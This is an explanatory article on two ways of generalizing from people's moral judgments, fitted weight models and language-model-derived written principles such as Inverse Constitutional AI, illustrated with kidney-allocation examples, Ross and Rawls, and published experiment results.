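# Fitted weights and written principles as ways to generalize from moral judgments

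## Learning from moral judgments: cases, features and principles

Learning from moral judgments means collecting people's verdicts on particular cases and using them to reach verdicts on new ones. Psychologists do this to explain how people judge. Computer scientists mostly hope to build machines whose decisions respect what people care about, in fields such as organ allocation and self-driving cars. The Commonsense Norm Bank, the training data for a model called Delphi, holds 1.75 million judgments, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Even a collection this large usually won't include the next case, so some method is needed to generalize from the existing verdicts.

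Researchers use two methods to generalize from moral judgments. In one, they list in advance the facts that may count, then estimate from the judgments how much each fact counts. The other uses a language model, a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to answer written requests. The model reads the judgments, proposes general written principles that would explain them, and applies those principles to new cases.

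### What a moral judgment looks like as data

The simplest kind of case offers two options, and a person picks one. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with twenty people in the United States about who should get a donated kidney. Participants chose between two patients at a time, each described by six facts: the years of life a transplant would add, number of dependants, obesity level, weekly working hours after the operation, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes.

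A similar invented case, using three of those facts, can illustrate both methods. One kidney is available for two patients.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 20 | 10 |
| Years on the waiting list | 2 | 5 |
| Dependants | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a respondent gives the kidney to B. The record of that judgment consists of six numbers and a letter, with no reason given. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, make the same complaint about data on people's choices between two chatbot answers, which record what each person chose but not why.

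The missing reason matters because different reasons can produce the same choice. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed cared about waiting time as a sign of urgency, others as a measure of how long the patient had suffered, and others because they thought it fair to favour whoever had waited longest. Four interviewees counted waiting time only once it fell between five and ten years, the average life expectancy on dialysis that the researchers had given them. Interviewees also differed on dependants. Some considered how many a patient had, some considered only whether the patient had any, and two thought dependants mattered only if they were young.

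Suppose three respondents all give the kidney to B, but for different reasons. One puts the longest wait first, one puts any patient with dependants before any patient without, and one considers only waits of five years or more. Their records are identical. If B had waited a year less, the respondent with the five-year threshold would no longer have a reason to prefer B. If instead A had a dependant, the respondent who puts dependants first would no longer have a reason to prefer B. Generalizing from verdicts means choosing among the many rules that fit the cases already judged but give different answers on the next one. More cases narrow the choice but cannot settle it, because any new case may differ from all the old ones in some respect that matters.

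The kidney example has such a respect in store. It later emerges that patient A once donated a kidney to a stranger, a fact that no earlier case contained. Many people would think this bears on who should get the kidney now, and it belongs to a class that needs a name. A new kind of consideration is a morally relevant fact of a type that was either absent from the cases used to fit the model or constant across them. (A fact that never varies between the options cannot explain any choice between them, so for this purpose it might as well be missing.)

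### The two methods in outline

A feature is a property of a case, expressed as a number or a category, that a model may use, such as years on the waiting list in the kidney example. A weight is a number, estimated from people's choices, that expresses how strongly a feature counts for or against an option. A weight model scores each option by adding up its features times their weights, then turns the difference between the scores into a probability that a person would choose one option over the other. In the example, A is ahead by ten years of life and B by three years of waiting and one dependant, so the prediction depends on whether the ten years outweigh the waiting and the dependant together. People's choices determine the weights, but someone has to decide which features to include before the fitting starts. Keswani and colleagues took theirs from earlier studies of what people consider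 relevant, and included working hours partly as a check, because participants in past studies had given that feature little or no weight.

A principle is a general statement in ordinary language about what favours or rules out an option, such as "prefer the patient who has waited longer". A constitution is a list of principles used together to judge cases. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) introduced a method of the same name for finding a constitution. It defines the task as producing principles from which a language model can reconstruct the original choices as well as possible. Clifford and colleagues divide the work into three roles. The discoverer is a language model that proposes principles from labelled cases. The annotator is a language model that takes one principle and one case and returns a vote for the first option, a vote for the second, or "not applicable". The executor turns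 the constitution into a final verdict, and it may be a language model, a simple count of votes, a ranking of the principles or a fitted formula. Reconstruction accuracy is the share of held-out human choices that a constitution and its executor reproduce. Held-out choices are those used neither to search for principles nor to fit the executor.

In the kidney example, "prefer the patient who has waited longer" yields a vote for B, and "prefer the patient who would gain more years of life" yields a vote for A. A third candidate, "do not leave young children without a parent", is harder to apply because the record shows that B has one dependant but not whether this is a small child or an elderly mother. The annotator must either guess or answer that the principle does not apply. Any language model that applies the words of a principle to a case, whether as annotator or as executor, is an interpreting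 model. A weight model does not need one at the moment of judgment, because it only does arithmetic on features that someone has already recorded.

### Ross's duties and the search for rules

Philosophers had both ideas long before there was software for either. The idea of weighing owes most to the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross (1930), who held in *The Right and the Good* that several duties, which he called prima facie duties, can bear on a single act. Each would settle what to do if nothing else of moral importance were at stake. When they conflict, the right act is the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) lists five basic ones: to keep promises, to repair past wrongs, to return services, to promote the general good and not to injure others. In Ross's example, someone has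 promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose but could help the victims of an accident by breaking the promise. The promise still counts, but helping counts for more.

Ross thought that we have a duty to keep promises that is separate from the good they do. If keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for the person it was made to, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else, he denied that the extra unit frees us from the promise. A weight model can accommodate this by including "a promise was made" as a feature with its own weight, but Ross would have resisted assigning that weight. He saw no general rules for comparing the stringency of duties, except that duties of promise-keeping, reparation and gratitude are very stringent, and he left the decision in each case to a reflective judgment that he admitted was highly fallible. A weight model thus keeps Ross's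 separate duties but gives them fixed weights that apply in every case. Some philosophers did want a way to weigh Ross's duties, though they did not have numbers in mind. The encyclopedia entry on Ross cites the American philosopher John Rawls's complaint that a theory of several principles, without ethical criteria for weighing them, is only "half a conception".

The second method descends from the search for general rules that cover particular verdicts. The encyclopedia's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) says that many moral theorists have seen their central task as stating and defending moral principles, or one ultimate principle such as "maximize impersonal happiness". The entry distinguishes two roles for a principle. A standard explains why acts are right or wrong, while a guide helps people decide and need not explain anything. For example, "buy low and sell high"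 defines success on the stock market but is useless as advice, and "have a diversified portfolio" is a better guide. Principles that a language model extracts from choices are not automatically standards or guides, because the extraction tests only whether they reproduce the choices.

Rawls proposed a very similar method in 1951, in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*. Like the modern method, his began with judgments given without reasons, each holding that one interest should prevail over others in light of the facts. He then looked for an "explication", a set of general directives in ordinary language that would lead any competent person who applied them intelligently and consistently to the same verdicts, "case by case". An explication is not an analysis of what moral words mean or a theory of what caused the judgments. The only way to show that it fails is to find a judgment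 within its range that it contradicts or does not cover. Reconstruction accuracy is a graded form of this test. Rawls meant his directives for human readers and required that an average competent person be able to grasp them, whereas the modern method has a language model interpret the principles.

The two ancestors overlap, since Ross's duties are themselves principles. The encyclopedia's entry on particularism classes him as accepting general principles about what counts but doubting that there are general principles for the final verdict. The same mixture appears in software, where a constitution with several principles needs some way to settle conflicts among them.

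### Predicting a judgment and deciding well

A model built from people's moral judgments may be meant to predict how people would judge a new case or to decide the case well, and writers on the subject often don't distinguish between these aims. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that early work on language models and morality focused on whether a model could reproduce human judgments. Success at this does not show that the judgments are good.

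In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) distinguish two meanings of "values". The word can mean what people in fact find desirable, which observation can establish, or it can mean ethical principles, which they think observation alone cannot establish. They argue that inferring "this is right" from "people judge this right" is a form of the naturalistic fallacy. Their example is the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare when it must harm someone. Researchers used the answers to infer how much value people put on saving, say, a young person over an old one. Kim and colleagues accept the result as a summary of cultural preferences, but object to using it to make a car moral. A culture may set less value on the members of some minority, and a model that accurately represented its preferences would reproduce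 that bias. If the designers leave race out of their scenarios to avoid this, they are making an ethical choice themselves, and they still haven't examined the other preferences.

Kim and colleagues reasonably refuse to close the gap by assuming that machines ought to reflect the values people actually show, since most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery. Ross offers a better defence of starting from judgments. He treats the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people as the data of ethics, just as sense-perceptions are the data of natural science. In both fields, some data must be rejected when they conflict with others that stand up better to scrutiny. Kim and colleagues answer that thoughtful experts often disagree and that nobody has shown how to put the theory into practice. Rawls's article takes a position between the two. It treats an explication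 as an empirical inquiry, but one that is likely to lead to justifiable principles if its judgments are chosen carefully.

It is hard to say how carefully considered a moral judgment must be before a method should learn from it. Rawls admitted only judgments about real conflicts of interest, preferably not especially hard ones, that the judge felt sure of and that competent people would repeat at other times. The data for the methods compared here seldom meet those conditions. Keswani and colleagues included two hypothetical comparisons because people in an earlier study had often changed their answers to them. The twenty participants divided 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other. Four changed an opinion during the interview after being asked for their reasons, two of them about whether dependants matter at all. Whether a model of those two people should reproduce their earlier or later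 opinion depends on its purpose. If the model is meant to predict their answers, the choice depends on the conditions in which they will next be asked. If it is meant to help make good decisions, the later opinion has a better claim because they had thought about it, though it could still be mistaken. A model that matched every participant perfectly would also reproduce the preference for patients with dependants, which some other participants thought unfair to people without children.

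Reconstruction accuracy measures how well a model predicts people's verdicts. It indicates good decisions only to the extent that those verdicts deserve to be followed, which fitting cannot establish. Fitting can, however, show which factors people apparently took into account, so that they or their critics can object to those factors.

### Four tests and a question

Four criteria besides accuracy matter in choosing between the methods. The first is interpretability, which is whether a reader can understand from the weights or principles how a verdict comes about. The second is how a method handles a kind of consideration that nobody foresaw, such as A's donation, even if it handles it by ignoring it. The third is how many judged cases a method needs before its output can be trusted. The fourth is auditability, which is whether an outsider can check that the published weights or principles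 really produced a given verdict, and can reproduce it. Auditability is easy to confuse with interpretability, but a principle that everyone understands may still leave no record of how an interpreting model applied it.

Written principles may depend on imposed features just as a weight model does, but in a way that is harder to see. The weight model can't account for the donation, because donation isn't one of the three features on its list. The principle "Favour those who have made sacrifices for others" would seem to cover the donation, although nobody ever listed it. But the interpreting model still has to determine whether giving away a kidney is a sacrifice of the relevant kind, whether it still counts years afterwards, and whether it counts for enough to set against B's longer wait. It may do this using features it acquired from its training text, which nobody chose and nobody can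 identify by reading the principles.

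## How weight models turn choices into trade-offs

A weight model gives each option a score, the sum of its features times their weights, and most often turns the gap between two scores into a probability with this formula:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Here P(A) is the probability that a person chooses option A, and e is a constant, about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A leads by one point, the probability is 0.73, and if it leads by three points, it is 0.95. A larger lead makes A more likely to be chosen but never certain.

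In the kidney example, suppose the weights are 0.10 for each year of life gained, 0.20 for each year on the waiting list and 0.50 for each dependant.

| Feature | Weight | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 0.10 | 20 × 0.10 = 2.0 | 10 × 0.10 = 1.0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 0.20 | 2 × 0.20 = 0.4 | 5 × 0.20 = 1.0 |
| Dependants | 0.50 | 0 × 0.50 = 0 | 1 × 0.50 = 0.5 |
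| Score | | 2.4 | 2.5 |

A's score is 0.1 below B's, so P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^0.1), or about 0.475. If the weights describe one person, that person would pick A in slightly under half of such cases. A hospital using the weights to decide rather than to predict would normally ignore the probability and give the kidney to B, who has the higher score.

### Weights as exchange rates

A weight means little on its own because it depends on the units. If the hospital recorded waiting time in months, the weight on it would fall from 0.20 to about 0.017, even though nobody's views had changed. The ratio between two weights is more informative because it works as an exchange rate. Dividing 0.20 by 0.10 shows that a year of waiting counts for as much as two years of life gained, and dividing 0.50 by 0.10 shows that a dependant counts for as much as five years of life gained. B's three extra years of waiting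 are therefore worth six years of life and the dependant is worth five, for a total of eleven against A's lead of ten. If A stood to gain 21 years instead of 20, the two scores would be equal.

The overall size of the weights reflects how consistently a person applies the same trade-offs. Multiplying all three weights by ten leaves every exchange rate unchanged, but the gap between the patients grows from 0.1 to 1 and P(A) falls from 0.475 to 0.27. Small weights mean that the person's answers vary, or that the person responds to things the features leave out.

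### How fitting works

The usual way to estimate the weights is maximum likelihood. Any set of weights gives a probability to each choice people made. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole record, and the method picks the weights that make it largest. Suppose the record holds a single choice, in which a respondent gave the kidney to B. The weights above give that choice a probability of 0.525. Weights of 0.20 per year gained, 0.10 per year waited and 0.50 per dependant would put A ahead by 4.2 to 3.0 and give the choice of B a probability of only 0.23, so they fit the record less well.

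A computer starts with a guess at the weights and improves it in small steps. If people chose the longer-waiting patient more often than the current weights predict, it raises the weight on waiting. It stops when, for every feature, the predictions match the choices on average. The log-likelihood has no false peaks, so the search does not get stuck on a second-best answer, which is a large part of why researchers like the additive form.

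One choice cannot determine three weights, or even their overall scale. Doubling all of them raises the probability of choosing B from 0.525 to 0.55, and multiplying them by a hundred raises it to 0.99995, so the likelihood keeps improving as the weights grow. Fitting gives finite weights only when no set of weights gets every choice right. Some inconsistency in the answers is therefore useful, because the method uses it to estimate how close the choices were.

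### Early applications

The first attempt to do this at very large scale used the Moral Machine, the website on self-driving cars. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, had 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 visitors, whom they treated as voters. They described each outcome by 23 features: whether the people at risk were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, how many there were of each of twenty types of character (pregnant woman, male athlete, dog and so on), and the total number of characters. They fitted a separate set of weights for every voter, using a curve based on the normal distribution that has nearly the same shape as the formula above.

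Because a car with failed brakes has no time to run 1.3 million models, Noothigattu and colleagues took the plain average of all the voters' weights and had the car choose the outcome that scored highest on that average. They proved that, when this single model stands in for the voters, its choice is acceptable under a wide class of voting rules. They also compared the averaged model with an election based on each individual model's ranking of the outcomes. The two picked the same winner in 98.2 per cent of test cases with two outcomes and 95.1 per cent of those with ten.

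This is good evidence that averaging loses little, but it cannot show that the individual models were right. An average can also describe nobody's view. If half the voters put a weight of 0.50 on each dependant and the other half put −0.50, the average is zero, so dependants have no effect on the model's result even though every voter thought they mattered.

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, used the same website but did not give each type of character its own weight. They drew up a table of zeros and ones that maps 24 recorded facts onto 18 more abstract features, such as "old", "female" and "non-human". An elderly man and an elderly woman both count towards "old", and a respondent who saves a female doctor may be responding to her being a doctor, to her being female or to both. (The paper calls the fitted weights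 "moral principles", but they are numbers and not principles in the sense used here.)

The researchers assumed that the weights of people in one group, such as a country, cluster around a group average, and they estimated that average and each person's weights together. The estimate for each person therefore also uses everybody else's answers, which helps when that person has given only a few.

To test the model, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues fitted it to eight judgments from each respondent and predicted the other five. Weights on abstract features predicted judgments better than separate weights for each character, and the full model improved steadily as they added respondents. They also found that 1,727 American respondents took longer to answer dilemmas where the fitted probability was near one half, which suggests that the gap between two scores is related to how hard a choice feels.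 *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses the same representation to fit 24 weights for each of 137 countries.

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) studied kidney exchanges in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are medically incompatible with them swap donors, and a computer looks for the set of swaps that helps the most patients. Often several sets help equally many, and the researchers wanted to break such ties in line with public opinion. They described patients by three attributes with two values each, which makes eight kinds of patient, and asked 289 people to judge all 28 possible pairs. They estimated the following scores, with the most favoured kind of patient set at 1.

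| Age | Alcoholic drinks before diagnosis | Other major health problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 a day | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 a day | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

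These scores use a different scale from those in the kidney example. The probability of choosing one patient over another is the first patient's score divided by the sum of both scores, so the top patient is chosen over the next with probability 1 / 1.236, or 81 per cent. Taking logarithms of the scores converts them to the additive scale, and the formula is then the same as before.

A score of 1 against 0.236 means that most people would choose to save the first patient over the second. Freedman and colleagues warn against reading it to mean that saving the first is more than four times as important, since people could agree on the choice while thinking the difference small. To test whether the size of the gaps mattered, the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order and reran their simulated exchange. There was almost no change in who got a kidney. They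 never let the scores outweigh the number of patients saved, because their survey had not asked anyone to choose between groups of different sizes. When weights only break ties, getting the order right may be enough. The order did matter, as the most favoured kind of patient found a match nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the difference was among pairs whose blood types made them hard to match.

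Each kind of patient has its own score, so the results allow a rough check on whether the effects of different traits add up. If they added up exactly, skin cancer would lower the logarithm of the score by the same amount for everyone. The actual drop ranges from 1.06 to 1.44, depending on the patient's age and drinking. Heavy drinking lowers the logarithm by 1.82 to 2.27, and being 70 instead of 30 lowers it by 2.21 to 2.66. Adding the effects is a decent approximation here, though the cases were about as simple as possible.

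### What the designer fixes

Besides choosing the features, the designer decides how to code them and how they combine, and no amount of fitting will change those decisions.

Asking the public which features to consider reduces the designer's part in the choice but does not remove it. Freedman and colleagues had 100 people each name four attributes that a kidney policy should consider and four that it should not. Age got 80 mentions as an attribute to consider, health behaviour such as diet and drug use got 53, and general health got 44. But the researchers had given age as an example in their instructions. They also sorted the answers into categories, cut the list off before dependants (18 mentions), and chose drinking to represent health behaviour and skin cancer to represent general health. They discarded attributes that the existing American system already used. That system's priorities,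 set by a committee, took account of whether a patient had previously donated an organ, as patient A has.

A missing feature can also distort the weights on the others. Several of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees used a patient's age as a stand-in for the years a transplant would add. If a model includes only one of these features, that feature's weight will partly reflect what people think of the other. Large prediction errors may be a sign that a feature is missing, but they don't show which one.

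Coding means deciding how a fact becomes a number. In the kidney example, the designer could record how many dependants a patient has or only whether the patient has any. Both codings give A and B the same points, but a patient with three dependants would get 1.5 points if the designer counts them and 0.5 if not. Freedman's patients are either 30 or 70, so the results don't directly show how to treat a patient of 50. The researchers also decided which characters share which trait in the table that maps Moral Machine characters onto abstract features.

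The additive form is a claim about how moral reasons combine. It implies that a tenth year of waiting counts exactly as much as the first, that a year of life counts the same whether or not the patient has children, and that enough of one good can make up for any lack of another. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) contrasts this view, which is standard in decision theory, with theories in which some considerations are vetoes or strict priorities that no lower-ranked consideration can outweigh.

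A weight model can imitate a strict priority as long as the features have limits. If patients never differ by more than 40 years of life gained and five dependants, those differences are worth at most 6.5 points together on the weights above. A weight of 7 on each whole year of waiting would then always put the longest wait first. But if a patient who has waited a year less than another stands to gain 80 more years of life, the model can put that patient first.

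### What people say they do

The interviews by Keswani and colleagues are the best evidence available here on whether people weigh features in this way. Ten of the twenty participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before counting it. Some did this because small differences seemed not worth considering. One participant who cared about waiting time ignored it when the patients' waits differed by only two years, and decided by years of life instead. Others stopped comparing the patients on a feature once both had passed some threshold. One of these participants thought that leaving two children without a parent was not clearly worse than leaving one.

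Some participants ranked the features. One looked at years of life first and turned to dependants only if the years were close. For others, the importance of a feature depended on the rest of the case. One participant put more weight on waiting time when the patients were otherwise similar. A plain weight model gives a feature the same weight whatever the other features are.

The interviews partly support weighing. Four participants awarded points to each patient in hard cases, which is close to what a weight model does. When the researchers described five ways of deciding, many participants said that assigning weights and adding them up was closest to their own. When asked for the weights, they could say which features counted for more but not by how much. This is a reasonable argument for estimating the weights from people's choices.

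The four participants who changed their opinions as they talked are harder for a weight model to accommodate. One had said that working hours shouldn't matter, then began to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant. A fixed set of weights cannot represent this kind of learning, which differs from the ordinary instability of people's answers. Still, the study covers twenty people with three comparisons each, and it relies on their own accounts of their reasoning. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have been influenced by considerations they did not mention. The thresholds people report in interviews may also differ from the ones they use when choosing.

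### Thresholds, interactions and trees

Defenders of weight models can reasonably reply that the score has to be additive only in the features the designer chooses, and these can be complicated. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that any nonlinear function of the raw facts can enter the model as a further feature.

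To model the respondent who considers only waits of five years or more, the designer can replace years of waiting with a yes-or-no feature, "has waited at least five years", and give it a weight of, say, 1.0. The scores are then 2.0 for A and 2.5 for B, and P(A) is 0.38. If B had waited four years instead of five, B's score would drop to 1.5 and P(A) would rise to 0.62. In the original model, the same change moves P(A) only from 0.475 to 0.525. The designer can also include an interaction as a feature, such as "years of life gained, if the patient has no dependants".

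The designer does not have to guess where the thresholds are. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) keep the sum but fit a curve to the data for each feature, which can rise steadily, flatten out or jump. The curve for one feature can also depend on the value of another. In two studies, 55 people made many choices between kidney patients. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's choices and compared it with the plain weight model and with a decision tree, which reaches a verdict through a series of yes-or-no questions about the features.

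| Accuracy on held-out choices | First study (15 people) | Second study (40 people) | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weight model | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Weight model with learned curves | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The plain model does surprisingly well, given what people say in interviews. It was only four points behind even for the simulated people, whom the researchers had programmed to use thresholds and similar shortcuts. This is probably because a straight line rises wherever a step does, so the model gets most choices right and errs mainly near the step. The tree handles thresholds well but is worse at adding up many small advantages, and it was the least accurate on the real choices. The interviews are therefore a weaker objection to the accuracy of weight models on familiar cases than they seem.

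They are a stronger objection to treating the weights as an account of how somebody thinks. For one participant in the first study, the learned curves showed that having one dependant rather than none mattered far more than having a second, and that years of life counted only for patients without dependants. The plain model missed both patterns, yet it was 76 per cent accurate, compared with 78 per cent for the model with learned curves. Two models can therefore produce nearly all the same verdicts while describing quite different reasons for them.

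The richer model needs more weights. Three features need three weights, and letting every pair interact adds three more. With the 23 features of the Moral Machine study, the pairs add 253 weights, in a dataset where the average voter answered about 14 questions. Cousins and colleagues limited the number of weights by letting at most one feature affect the curves of the others and by requiring each curve to only rise or only fall. These restrictions are sensible, but each is another decision by the designer.

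A richer model is also harder to understand, because it no longer has a single exchange rate for each pair of features. With the five-year threshold above, the fifth year of waiting is worth ten years of life and every other year is worth nothing. With an interaction, the rate depends on the patient, so a reader needs a set of graphs instead of three numbers. Keswani and colleagues see a similar difficulty with models made entirely of rules, which might need an infeasibly large number of rules to cover every moral situation and would have to differ from person to person.

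All these additions rework facts already on the list, so none of them lets the model account for A's earlier donation. To include it, somebody has to add a column for earlier donations to the record, and people have to judge cases in which that column varies.

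## How a language model extracts principles from choices

Someone has to list the features before fitting a weight model. Inverse Constitutional AI gives that job to a language model, which reads the judged cases one at a time and suggests reasons for each choice. The method works back from the choices to a constitution. This reverses Constitutional AI, a training method in which developers write a constitution and a language model uses it to give feedback on chatbot answers.

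*Inverse Constitutional AI* states the task as an optimization problem:

maximize agreement(p, p_M(c)) over all constitutions c with at most n principles

Here p is the list of people's original choices, and p_M(c) is the list of choices a language model M makes on the same cases when given the constitution c to follow. Agreement is the percentage of cases on which the two lists match. The limit n keeps the constitution short enough to read. Without it, a constitution could contain one principle for every case and reproduce every choice without generalizing.

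Because the formula includes M, a constitution is the best one only for a particular language model, and another model may interpret the same words differently. No one can compute the maximum, because there is no limit to the sentences one could try. Instead, the algorithm generates many candidates and keeps those that score well on the recorded choices. Unlike maximum likelihood, it doesn't guarantee finding the best answer.

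### The five steps

The researchers designed the algorithm for pairs of chatbot answers in which a person has marked one as better. First, the discoverer sees a single pair and the person's choice, and proposes several candidate rules of ten words or fewer that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It does this twice for each pair, once when asked why the person chose that answer and once when told that the person was looking for bad answers. The researchers used two prompts because they found it hard to get both flattering and unflattering reasons from one.

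This produces many near-duplicates, so the second step groups similar candidates. An embedding model turns each candidate into a list of numbers, so that candidates with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard procedure called k-means then sorts the candidates into a fixed number of groups. The third step keeps one randomly chosen principle from each group.

The fourth step tests the remaining principles. For every pair in the record, the annotator votes on each principle separately, and the algorithm counts how often the vote matches the person's choice, how often it contradicts the choice and how often the principle does not apply. The fifth step removes principles that do not help to reproduce the choices. By default, it also removes those that apply to fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs, because they are considered too specific to generalize. It ranks the rest by right votes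 minus wrong votes and keeps the top n, which was five in most of the experiments.

To judge a new pair, the executor, also a language model, receives the whole constitution along with the two answers. It is told to follow the principles if they apply and otherwise to choose at random. The algorithm therefore tests principles one by one but uses them together. As a result, a principle that produces the same votes as another can be included without adding anything. An optional second round of clustering is meant to prevent this.

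### Principles for the kidney example

Suppose a hospital has recorded judgments on 100 pairs of patients, including a choice of B over A. From that pair alone, the discoverer might propose "favour the patient who has waited longer", "favour the patient who has dependants" and "favour the patient who would gain fewer years of life". The last is an odd reason to give someone a kidney, but it fits the choice as well as the others do. Other pairs suggest other candidates. Suppose five remain after clustering and sampling, and the annotator votes on the 100 pairs as follows (the numbers are invented).

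| Candidate: favour the patient who ... | Right | Wrong | Not applicable | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| would gain more years of life | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| has waited longer | 57 | 33 | 10 | 24 |
| has dependants, over one who has none | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| has three or more dependants | 6 | 1 | 93 | 5 |
| would gain fewer years of life | 30 | 60 | 10 | −30 |

The last candidate fails because it is wrong twice as often as it is right. The one about three or more dependants is right in six of the seven pairs it applies to, but seven pairs in a hundred is below the 10 per cent limit. This leaves a constitution of three principles:

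1. Favour the patient who would gain more years of life.
2. Favour the patient who has waited longer.
3. Favour the patient who has dependants over one who has none.

For patients A and B, the first principle favors A and the other two favor B. The standard instructions to the executor don't cover conflicts between principles, so the language model chooses how to resolve this one.

The principles also don't include amounts. "Has waited longer" produces the same vote whether the lead is one month or ten years, whereas the weight model had an exchange rate that made one dependant worth five years of life. An executor that sees the full record may still consider the size of a lead, but the constitution doesn't specify how.

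Thresholds are easier to express in words than in fitted weights. The discoverer can generate "favour a patient who has waited at least five years" without anybody adding a column to the data. But whether that principle survives is partly luck, because k-means may well group it with the similarly worded "has waited longer", and the random draw then keeps only one of them.

### Experiments with known and reversed preferences

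The first experiments in *Inverse Constitutional AI* used artificial data, so the researchers knew which rules lay behind the choices. They made three sets of 30 pairs, with ten pairs for each of three rules. The first set followed arbitrary preferences for cats over dogs, green over blue and lemon ice cream over raspberry. The second followed preferences that language models already have, for truthful, helpful and polite answers. The third reversed the labels of the second, so the answer labeled as better was always false, useless or rude.

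The experiment used GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI language model, in every role. Without a constitution, and told only to pick the better answer, its answers matched 38 per cent of the arbitrary choices, all of the conventional ones and none of the reversed ones. With a constitution, the figures were 87, 92 and 84 per cent, averaged over six runs. The algorithm had these same 30 pairs as input when it wrote the constitution, so the experiment shows that it can summarize a record of choices but does not show that it can predict new ones.

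The output is easy enough to read that an outsider can catch mistakes in it. The most successful constitution for the arbitrary tastes favours blue, although the paper gives the rule as green over blue. The constitution matched 97 per cent of the choices, which would be very unlikely if it had the colours reversed, so the error is probably in the paper's description of its data.

A harder test used AlpacaEval, a collection of 648 pairs of chatbot answers for which four people each picked the better one. In each run, the researchers drew 65 pairs to write a constitution from and a separate 65 to test it on. They did this once with the majority's choices and once with every choice reversed. They included the reversed choices because language models' own preferences already match most of the original ones, so a model can do well on those without using the principles. When the choices are reversed,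 the same preferences usually give the wrong answer, and a model has to follow the principles to do well.

| Labels and number of test pairs | Model that applies the constitution | With constitution | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 65 | GPT-4o | 68% | 73% |
| Original, 65 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67% | 65% |
| Reversed, 65 | GPT-4o | 66% | 27% |
| Reversed, 65 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 39% | 36% |
| Reversed, 324 | GPT-4o | 61% | 34% |
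| Reversed, 324 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 54% | 46% |

GPT-4o, a stronger model from the same company, gained 39 points from the constitution on the smaller reversed test and 27 points on the larger one, which used the whole collection, with 324 pairs for each half. GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse than a coin toss on the smaller test and only slightly better on the larger one. Both models used constitutions written by GPT-4o in the smaller test, so GPT-3.5-Turbo failed at applying the principles, not at finding them.

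These results are less impressive beside another of the paper's baselines. Simply reversing each of GPT-4o's ordinary verdicts would have matched 72 per cent of the reversed choices, against 66 per cent for the constitution. The constitutions for the reversed data mostly list faults, such as illogical or shallow answers and answers that break off without a conclusion. The researchers suspect that a few such principles may put the model into an "opposite persona", in which it picks the worse answer even on points the principles do not mention. If so, much of the gain comes from telling the model that these people like bad answers. The experiment is good evidence that written principles can override a model's own preferences, but weaker evidence that they capture the finer details of other people's preferences.

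The principles also worked to some extent when other models applied them. The researchers gave two Anthropic models the constitution that had done best on the reversed training pairs. Agreement rose from 24 to 59 per cent for Claude 3 Opus and from 37 to 60 per cent for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-4o reached 70 per cent with the same text, so the constitution's results varied by about ten points depending on the model, whereas a set of weights gives identical answers on any computer.

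Testing and filtering the principles contribute most to the algorithm's performance. When the researchers skipped both steps and picked principles at random from the clusters, agreement on the arbitrary tastes fell from 87 to 52 per cent, and GPT-4o's score on the reversed AlpacaEval pairs fell from 66 to 41 per cent. The discoverer's suggestions are thus little better than guesses until the annotator has checked them against the recorded choices. Removing duplicates mattered less, and scores on the reversed AlpacaEval pairs were higher without that step. On the arbitrary tastes, agreement also rose with the length of the constitution, from 52 per cent with one principle to 75 with three, 87 with five and 90 with ten. Although three rules had produced those data, the algorithm needed about five principles to be fairly likely to cover all three.

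The experiments used versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o from the first half of 2024, and several generations of models have followed. GPT-4o followed unwelcome principles far better than GPT-3.5-Turbo did, and a current model might do better still, so the percentages are a poor guide to what the method can achieve today.

Even with a better model, principles that reproduce people's choices would not necessarily explain them. On the original AlpacaEval labels, three of the six constitutions included a principle in favour of wordy or redundant answers, but hardly anyone sets out to reward redundancy. Longer answers may have contained more of what people wanted, and "redundant" happened to match the votes. *Inverse Constitutional AI* acknowledges that several different constitutions may fit the same data equally well, and that none of them can be taken as the reasoning people used. Readers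 can easily forget this because a principle written in plain English looks like somebody's reason.

### Later variants

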